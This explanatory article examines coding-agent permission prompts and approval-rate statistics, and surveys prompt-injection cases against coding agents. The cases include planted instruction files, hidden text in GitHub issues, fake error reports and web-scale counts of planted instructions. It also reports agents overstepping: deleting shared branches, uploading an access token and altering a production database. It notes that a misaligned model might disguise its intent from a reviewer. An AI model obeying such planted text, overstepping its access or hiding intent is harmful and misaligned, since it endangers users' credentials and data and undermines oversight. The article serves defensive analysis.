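# Prompt injection and what approval rates from ordinary use can show about attacks

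## Permission prompts, planted instructions and the dispute over approval rates

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs that use a large language model to do software work on someone's computer. They read and edit files, run commands and check the results. Because a command can delete data or send it to a stranger, both products can ask the user to approve or refuse an action before taking it. This request is called a permission prompt, and the approval rate is the share of prompts that users approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate in Claude Code at 97%.

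Both companies now argue that software should make most of these decisions instead of users, and they base part of their argument on how people answer the prompts. But people answer most prompts during ordinary work. The prompts exist partly to stop attacks in which an outsider plants instructions where the agent will read them, and approval rates from ordinary work may not show how people would answer during an attack.

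### How the agent works and where the prompt interrupts it

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle on which Codex runs. The agent program sends the model a text containing its standing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

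Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the everyday example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous step returned, so whatever the agent has read can influence what it does next. Claude Code can also run any command that its user could type into a terminal.

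The permission prompt appears after the model requests a tool call and before the program runs it. Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. The second choice creates an allow rule, which lets a class of commands run without further prompts.

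Codex asks for approval in different situations than Claude Code does. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user. Under the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before writing elsewhere or using the network. Claude Code users in Manual mode are therefore asked about many routine edits that Codex would make without asking, so the two products' approval rates average over different mixes of actions.

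Either product can also use an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or refuses actions in the user's place. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions with this reviewer on unless a setting overrides it, but users can still choose Manual mode.

### Prompt injection

"Prompt" also means the text that a program sends to a model, and prompt injection takes its name from that sense. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and these instructions turn the agent from its user's task to the attacker's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

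The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the weakness it describes has been hard to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers learned to prevent that attack because a database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so they can keep the two apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

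According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a prompt injection attack needs a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Coding agents tend to have both, since they read material that other people wrote and they run commands. OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who acts for an employer while strangers try to trick them into issuing refunds.

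Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a project that accepts contributions from the public. The agent reads the bug report and several files, one of which an outsider has edited to include text aimed at any agent that reads it. Many models would ignore the text, but this one takes it for part of the job. It next requests a command that serves the outsider, for example by copying the developer's login credentials to another machine, and the command appears as another step in the repair. In Manual mode, the agent stops and shows the command to the developer, who has just approved some edits and a test run and must now read the command and decide whether to approve it.

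The permission prompt is the developer's first decision about the attack, because the agent read the file without needing approval. For a user without a sandbox, it is also in practice the last point at which their own judgement can stop the attack. According to Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code, an approved shell command can write anywhere that the user's account can. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo an edit, but snapshots don't cover databases, live services or data that has left the machine. The user can interrupt a command while it runs, though a short transfer may finish before they react. A sandbox might still block the command if somebody configured one beforehand.

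That judgement may rest on little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt displays the command but not its effects on the user's files. A short command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user could read every prompt carefully and still miss an attack.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

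Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might propose something harmful, and attacks are only one of them.

The first cause is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further to reach it than the user would have allowed. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database, the one that serves real customers. The second cause is honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action will reach, for instance because it takes a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is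 a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this in practice.

Anthropic adds that the same defence, blocking the action, applies in all four cases. That is right for any single command, because a deleted database is lost regardless of who wanted it deleted. The cause matters much more for estimating how often a human or automated reviewer will notice a harmful command, because it determines who shaped the command the reviewer sees.

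Overeager actions and ordinary mistakes follow from the task and the model's habits, and nobody shapes them to get past the person reading the permission prompt. If an agent sets out to delete a set of branches, the prompt will usually show a command that deletes branches. But an attacker picks the goal, can try to influence how the command looks, and can discard the attempts that fail. David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an attack, and advises defenders to watch for the failed ones.

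A misaligned model would also be a kind of opponent, but it would be the agent itself. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an account of the automated reviewer in Codex, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that hides its intent may produce a request that looks benign. Only prompt injection lets an outsider choose the action, and that person can study the product and try a different approach later.

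In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement of the same name, the software developer Willison (2026) distinguishes more simply between agents that do damage by accident and agents that someone has subverted. Willison worries more about the second. Anthropic's engineers tuned their automated reviewer to detect overeagerness and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied specific examples of those. Both choices are reasonable, but everyday use supplies fewer examples of subversion, the more worrying danger.

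### Two inferences from one number

An approval rate in the high nineties invites two conclusions, and people who discuss it do not always keep them apart.

One reading is that nearly all the actions are fine, so the prompts are needless. This has some merit. Trębacz and colleagues describe the actions that make Codex stop as often mundane, such as network calls and simple scripts. They complain that a team of expert agents cannot halt every few minutes to wait for permission to contact a well-known website. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes a similar complaint about asking before every file edit and command, which it calls a safe default that prevents a user from starting a large task and walking away. Both companies kept the check but gave it to an automated reviewer instead of the user.

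The other conclusion is that people do not read the prompts, so the prompts do not protect them. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* already gave this as a reason to rely more on sandboxes. Trębacz and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, whether from fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

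Under either conclusion, the first step is to show users fewer prompts. If the prompts are needless, a company can remove them without replacing them, but if they fail to protect users, it needs an effective safeguard in their place.

The approval rate cannot show which conclusion is correct, because an attentive user who sees only harmless commands will approve nearly all of them, and so will a user who approves without looking. The premise of the first conclusion also weakens the second, since the more harmless the ordinary prompts are, the less a high rate shows about whether users are paying attention.

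Anthropic's published case for its automated reviewer relies partly on the second conclusion. The August article concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says that a 97% approval rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively rather than reviewing each command". That inference alone would be weak support, for the reason just given. Anthropic also cites other evidence: an experiment in which paid testers met a dangerous command partway through a coding session, attempts by its own staff and outside firms to defeat the reviewer, an independent evaluation of prompt injection, and an analysis of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. This evidence needs to be weighed separately, because an objection to the approval rate does not refute it.

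### The objection

Both inferences draw conclusions about what would happen in an attack from ordinary-use records, the logs of what users and agents do in normal work. Attacks in those logs are rare or unlabeled. The objection is that the records don't support either conclusion.

The problem with the first inference concerns the commands an agent proposes. If they are harmless when nobody interferes with it, that is good evidence about how agents behave without interference. But once an outsider has steered the agent, its proposals come from a different source, and we can infer little about them from a long run of sound bug fixes.

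For the second, the problem is that users may not respond to an attack as they do to routine requests. Users who approve test runs and file edits without reading them might still stop at a command that sends a file to an unfamiliar address, so the logs would make them look more careless than they are with dangerous actions. But if the attacker's command looks just like the forty before it, even a fairly careful user could approve it. The objection is therefore not a defence of permission prompts, because the catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses, could be higher or lower than the logs suggest.

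People can approve safe and unsafe requests at quite different rates. In one experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants shown a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55% of the unsafe ones. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI use approval rates on internal traffic to measure the usability of their own product, meaning how rarely the reviewer gets in the way. They use artificial test cases to measure safety, because internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". The same limit applies to records of human approvals. An analyst who wanted to learn from these records how users respond to attacks would need to know which prompts carried an attack, and an overall approval rate does not contain that information.

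## Approval records and developers' own accounts

Anthropic has published Claude Code's approval rate twice, as 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Refusals therefore fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. The company did not publish the number of prompts, the dates or the mix of users behind either figure, so a change in counting method could explain part of the difference.

In August Anthropic compared the 97% with the rate at which users reject plans. Claude Code can draw up a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it before work begins, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more carefully than individual commands. The comparison rules out the simplest explanation of the 97%, that users approve whatever appears on the screen. But plans are also easier to disagree with, because a plan covers the whole task and there are usually several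 sensible ways to build a feature. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, but has little reason to reject a command that runs the project's tests. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% probably reflects this difference, though the two rates alone can't show how much.

### Prompts that never appear

An approval rate covers only the prompts that users see, and users have considerable control over which prompts appear. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes three kinds of rule: deny rules block an action, ask rules make the program prompt for it, and allow rules let it run. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule for the same command. The approval rate therefore excludes actions that the user has chosen always to allow or always to deny.

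The approval rate can therefore change even when users read prompts just as carefully as before. Suppose users answer 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97%. They then write allow rules that cover 500 of the commands they had been approving. They now see 500 prompts, refuse the same 30, and have an approval rate of 94%. Deny rules raise the rate. If the users had instead written rules to block 20 of the 30 commands they refused, they would approve 970 of the remaining 980 prompts, or about 99%.

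As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many users write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. Nearly half of all command-line users have in effect given the agent free use of the shell if the shares are of all active users, and about a quarter have if they are only of those who have written a rule.

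Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found the same habit in the company's internal traffic, where "a sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. These employees work at a company that builds coding agents, so it seems unlikely that they had never heard of the risk.

The security firm UpGuard provides some evidence from outside the two companies. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found that users had given the agent extensive rights to download material and to read, write and delete files without asking. The sample is unusual, however, because these files store a user's saved approvals and personal overrides, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* says that this type of file is not uploaded with the project. Developers who published theirs anyway may be less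 careful than most, or may organise their projects differently.

Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code in its bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is hard to interpret because "don't ask again" might cover only a single harmless command. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which is a clearer measure. Those sessions don't count toward the approval rate unless the user switches to another mode partway through. If the least attentive users are the ones who turn prompts off, the 97% approval rate comes from comparatively attentive users. But turning prompts off isn't always a sign of carelessness, since some people do it because they work in a sandbox and consider that better protection.

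Allow rules and bypass mode both remove approvals from the count, so their wider use should lower the approval rate. The published rate went up. If Anthropic measured it the same way both times, something else must have outweighed their effect. The agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions as the underlying models improved, users may have become less attentive, or the mix of users may have changed.

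The settings are better evidence than the approval rate of how much of a burden the prompts are. An approval takes one click and could be given for almost any reason, whereas people make the effort to write a rule or choose a different mode because the prompts slow them down. Anthropic treats many of the resulting rules as unsafe. When a user enters auto mode, which turns on Claude Code's automated reviewer, the program sets aside the broadest rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic explained in March that the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise bypass the reviewer. The same broad rules still apply in Manual mode, so those commands run there without the user seeing them.

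### One deployment, two approval rates

OpenAI's figures show how much an approval rate depends on which actions are counted. In April 2026 Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review, while the other 720 had to reach outside it and went to the automated reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three, so the reviewer cut interruptions by a factor of 240 in this example. That is close to the factor of roughly 200 that OpenAI reports for its deployment.

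The snapshot yields two approval rates:

| Denominator | Total | Denied | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that reached the reviewer | 720 | 7 | 99.03% |
| All actions | 10,000 | 7 | 99.93% |

OpenAI reports approval rates of 99.1% for actions that reached the reviewer and 99.93% for all actions. The 99.1% differs slightly from the snapshot's 99.03% because it comes from a separate measurement on real traffic. Both rates reflect the same reviewer's decisions, but the higher one also counts as approved the 9,280 actions that the reviewer never examined.

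The approval rate also depends on where the sandbox boundary is. If OpenAI enlarged the sandbox so that half of the 720 actions could run inside it, and the reviewer still denied the same seven, it would approve 353 of 360 requests, or 98.1%. The rate for all actions would stay at 99.93%. A reader who saw only the 98.1% might conclude that the reviewer had become stricter. For the same reason, we can't compare the 97% for people using Claude Code with the 99.1% for OpenAI's reviewer and infer that the reviewer is more lenient, since the two products stop for different actions.

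The denial rate is higher when counted by session than by action. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one denial, according to Anthropic. This is compatible with a denial rate of around 1% per action. If a session contains a dozen reviewed actions and each has a 0.9% chance of denial, the chance of at least one denial is about 10%.

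OpenAI uses these acceptance rates only to judge usability, which fits how it calculated the 99.1%. Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved in a sample of internal work from March 2026 and measured how often the automated reviewer would have approved them too. This is a sensible test of friction, since a reviewer that refuses what users want will annoy them, but it treats each user's approval as correct. In the same article, they complain that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of those approvals may have been mistakes, and some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct. A higher score means fewer interruptions, but it could also mean that the reviewer repeats more of the users' errors.

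The company had too few real dangerous actions to measure safety, so it used synthetic ones, with separate sets for overeager actions and prompt injection. The reviewer should refuse every action in both sets, so the result is a catch rate, the share of actions it refuses. Anthropic had the same shortage. For its March tests, it drew 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work but could assemble only 52 real overeager actions. These came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set includes only cases that someone noticed.

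### Users who stop approving but keep watching

Users who let an agent act without asking for approval may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows each user message), compared with about 5% for newer users.

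Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The company also mentions other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so everyone began by approving actions and some users changed the settings only later. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them however they supervise the agent.

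Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 of the interruptions by reason, which gives a better idea of what these users watch for. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind about what they wanted. None of the published categories is about a suspected attack, although the list is not exhaustive. Experienced users evidently follow the progress of the work, but these reasons don't show whether they would notice one hostile command in the middle of it.

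Independent logs show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish records of their work with coding agents, about 69% of it with Claude Code. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, slightly below Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after the agent had answered, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, and a language model did the classifying, so the exact numbers may not apply to other users. Still, users who object in half of all turns do not seem passive. If they also approve nearly every command, a likely reason is that they judge the agent by its results and pay less attention to the steps. That works for bugs, which the user can fix later,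 but not for a leaked password.

### What developers say they do

Approval logs don't show whether developers read a request before approving it, so researchers have also asked developers directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of the respondents, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Approvals for outside services are particularly relevant to attacks because these services can give stolen data a way off the machine.

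Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who read an agent's code carefully also read its requests carefully. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including access to secrets and destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, unlike a bare command.

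Most surprisingly, 70% of the respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Some respondents may have learned about the risks because their own loose habits had caused trouble. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that publicity about attacks will by itself get people to read approval prompts.

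Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these answers have limits. People may misremember what they do, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The researchers also did not ask about allow rules, so two respondents with the same answer could be seeing different prompts. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast responses, and this screening may have removed some honest participants.

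For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. The answers are sensitive to wording, though. When another survey question asked about attention to permissions in general, 70.1% said that they paid close attention. A questionnaire therefore cannot show precisely how many developers read permission prompts.

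The interviews are more useful for explaining why attention declines. Participants described far more requests than they could review, deadlines that left no time for reading, and long runs of prompts that looked alike. One recalled that after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others paid less attention because they relied on a sandbox to contain mistakes. An approval log would show the same clicks for someone who had given up on reviewing and someone who had deliberately chosen to rely on another safeguard.

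Salerno and colleagues therefore conclude that a product that learns from past approvals should not treat them as settled preferences, because many come from fatigue or time pressure. The same caution applies to a "don't ask again" button, because a tired user who clicks it to get rid of a prompt gives standing permission through inattention.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also say they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds say they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. If developers really behave like this, they would catch some attacks that their general approval rate suggests they would miss, namely those in which the command looks out of place. An attacker's command that resembles the rest of the task would give them none of these cues.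 These answers also describe intentions, which researchers can check only by watching what people do when a dangerous command appears, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

### Does scrutiny fall with practice?

A record that follows the same people over time is better evidence than a survey asking whether they have become less careful. One such record covers a related activity, the review of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project that somebody must approve before they become part of it. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code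 fell by 22% from the first tenth of each reviewer's history to the last.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone, since approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, better than it fits a reasoned increase in trust.

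That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The coding agents received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and say they cannot rule out this explanation. They also report that approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

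Baumann and colleagues met the same problem in their session logs. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code in a session, compared with 55.9% when users and the agent both wrote code. The researchers note that the higher rate could mean the code was better targeted or that users scrutinized it less. A rise in acceptance of commands, lines of code or pull requests is ambiguous in the same way, and resolving the ambiguity requires an independent measure of the quality of what was accepted.

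The reviewers in Yu's data approved only about a third of submissions, compared with 97% for permission prompts. They were reviewing finished code and could take hours over it. A developer answering a permission prompt has to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of other work. Because the tasks differ so much, we can infer little about permission prompts from the size of the decline among reviewers, but the decline does make developers' own reports of fading attention more believable.

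### Harm in ordinary sessions

Approval records and surveys show that approval prompts are burdensome, that many developers answer some of them out of habit, and that a large share have found ways around them. To learn whether these habits lead to damage, we need to compare them with records of damage. Anthropic has published one such comparison, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.

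A model graded each flagged session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 was a fully reversible action on local files, 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm that users had requested. Anthropic found an unrequested action with a severity of 7 or more in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and in 2.4% of those that used auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

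This evidence has an advantage over an approval rate because it concerns consequences in people's actual work. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the modes requires knowing how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each, which Anthropic did not report. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 100 flagged under manual approval and 300 under auto mode, the published percentages would correspond to about six seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and seven under auto mode, and auto mode would have no advantage. If the same number were flagged in each mode, auto mode's advantage would be as large as the percentages suggest. Anthropic also reported no sample sizes and no check of the model's grades against human judgement.

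The users had chosen their own modes, too. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in late March and made it generally available on 10 July, so the auto mode sessions came from early adopters, who may have worked on different kinds of projects from the people who stayed with manual approval. Anthropic also did not say whether users had been asked to approve the harmful actions in the manual sessions. Many users have broad allow rules, so some of those actions may have run without a prompt. In that case the comparison would still be evidence against manual mode as people use it, but it would not show that a user had read a dangerous request and approved it.

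The comparison is less informative about attacks. The grading distinguished what the user had asked for from what the agent did without being asked, but it had no category for actions that an outsider had caused. A successful prompt injection would have counted as unrequested harm, along with every misread instruction and overambitious clean-up. Since attacks are rare in ordinary work, the totals must consist mainly of the agent's own errors. The model also graded only sessions that the safety systems had flagged, and those systems would more readily detect a deleted database than a small transfer of data that an attacker had designed to look routine.

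Logs can be hard to interpret even when they contain what looks like an attack. In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic grouped tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models, and one of the riskiest groups involved hidden code for stealing access keys. The company believes many such cases were security tests, but it could not tell from the traffic which ones were real.

Public incident reports avoid some of these difficulties because they describe what happened and often why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and the rest describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In 105 reports, the user's role in approving actions contributed to the problem. The user had let actions run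 automatically in 80 of them, and in 31 the agent had asked for approval but the prompt did not make the action's effects clear. A few reports fall into both groups.

Most of the reports that involve user approval come from people who had stopped answering prompts. Their actions would not appear in an approval rate, whether that rate was 97% or 70% among people who still answer. Approvals of the uninformative prompts would appear in the rate as ordinary approvals.

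Only 21 of the 290 reports involve prompt injection. This count can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports represent and people report the harm they notice. Among the reports that show whether the user was aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately in 83% and never found out in 8%. Security researchers supplied the reports in the 8%, which typically concern the silent theft of credentials.

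## Reported attacks and counts of planted instructions

Published accounts of prompt injection against coding agents describe where the attacker put the text, what instructions it contained and what damage followed. They rarely describe the approval step, so readers usually have to work out from the setup whether anyone could have refused the agent's action.

### A planted instruction file

When a coding agent starts, it looks for instruction files in the current folder. Developers write these files to explain how to run a project's tests or format its code, and the agent follows them much as it would follow its user's instructions. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a hostile instruction file that the firm had found in a customer's Downloads folder, where browsers save files. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but told the agent to install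 a package (a bundle of ready-made code) containing known malware. The agent tried to install it, but the firm's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran.

The file and the malware were real, but nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, and the title of its report presents this as something attackers are doing. But the firm could not establish that this attacker had done it, as the security engineer Marc David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Users may also notice the download. According to David, when the news site BleepingComputer tried the firm's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a download notification, and Brave asked the user first.

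The firm's other evidence comes from its own tests. With the customer's file, Codex ran the payload in more than 90% of attempts, and most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file also got Codex to work without its usual approvals and sandbox. For Claude Code, the firm wrote its own file, designed to send the user's login token to a server the firm controlled. This worked in about half of the tests.

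Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, credits the approval request with stopping the attack in the other half. But Cornelißen also relays that Claude Code itself often refused to make the change, which doesn't count as a refusal by the user. In a laboratory test, whoever answers the approval request already knows that the file is hostile. In the customer's case, software stopped the attack. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often an unsuspecting developer would have refused.

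### Issue trackers and error reports

A GitHub issue is a bug report or request, and anyone with an account can file one on a public project. In January 2026, someone filed one with the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, who were using an agent to sort new issues automatically. Krebs on Security (2026), drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, reports that the title resembled a performance complaint but also contained an instruction for the agent to install a package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to put a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers ended up with an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent with full access to the machine.

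The sorting agent ran without a user, so nobody was there to refuse the first step. The people harmed had no decision to make either, because they received an update from a supplier they trusted, and the permission prompts in their own coding agents do not cover such updates.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a similar attempt from July 2026 against the project that develops Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A bug report looked like an ordinary complaint to a maintainer, but it also contained text that GitHub does not display. In that text, the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports received an instruction to expose the access token it was using. The text named a tool that the agent had, so the attacker had probably studied the project's setup.

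A subtler attempt appeared in the issues of a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot's owner uses a coding agent to build features that players ask for. One player's request for a new command contained a hidden instruction to give that player a million points and conceal the addition from reviewers. The agent would have carried this out by editing the game's code, as it does for every other request. In both this case and the Gemini one, the text is evidence that somebody attempted an attack, but it doesn't show that the agent obeyed.

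Agents that work for a user at a keyboard also read issues. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration in which text in an issue led an agent to read its user's private data. The user never saw an approval prompt because the agent's settings already permitted such reads.

Attackers can also plant instructions in error reports. Sentry is a service that collects errors from running software, and developers connect agents to it so that they can ask the agents to fix those errors. In June 2026 Tenet Security, which specialises in securing AI agents, showed that an outsider could submit a false error report containing instructions, which agents mistook for Sentry's own advice. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85%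 of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations exposed to the same attack.

This was research, and Muncaster mentions no damage, though code run this way would have had the developer's full privileges. He also doesn't say which approval settings the agents used. If approval prompts were on, somebody accepted the commands, and if they were off, the 85% measures only how readily the agents followed the instructions. The 85% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often users would approve such a command.

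### Planted text on the public web

Individual cases cannot show how common planted instructions are, so several groups have searched for them in bulk. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches, some in groups of similar ones and some individually. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

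Few of these instructions involved running commands or stealing data. More than half were meant to disrupt the reader's AI system, nearly always by asking for nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Only 157 contained destructive commands or something similar, and 13 were meant to extract confidential information. Those two groups are the closest to what a permission prompt guards against, but they make up only about 1% of the total and were aimed mainly at customer service agents.

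The planted instructions were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials. The models had no commands to run while summarising, so this figure does not measure how often coding agents fail.

Google published a similar search, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It scanned monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, for known phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and some contained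 commands to delete every file on the reader's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and concluded that most were the work of individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gave no counts, so the category could have grown from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The press coverage was more alarming than Google's findings. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which also covered a report that the security firm Forcepoint published that week, described a web slowly filling up with traps. Google described experiments of limited sophistication, though it expected attacks to become more common and more skilled.

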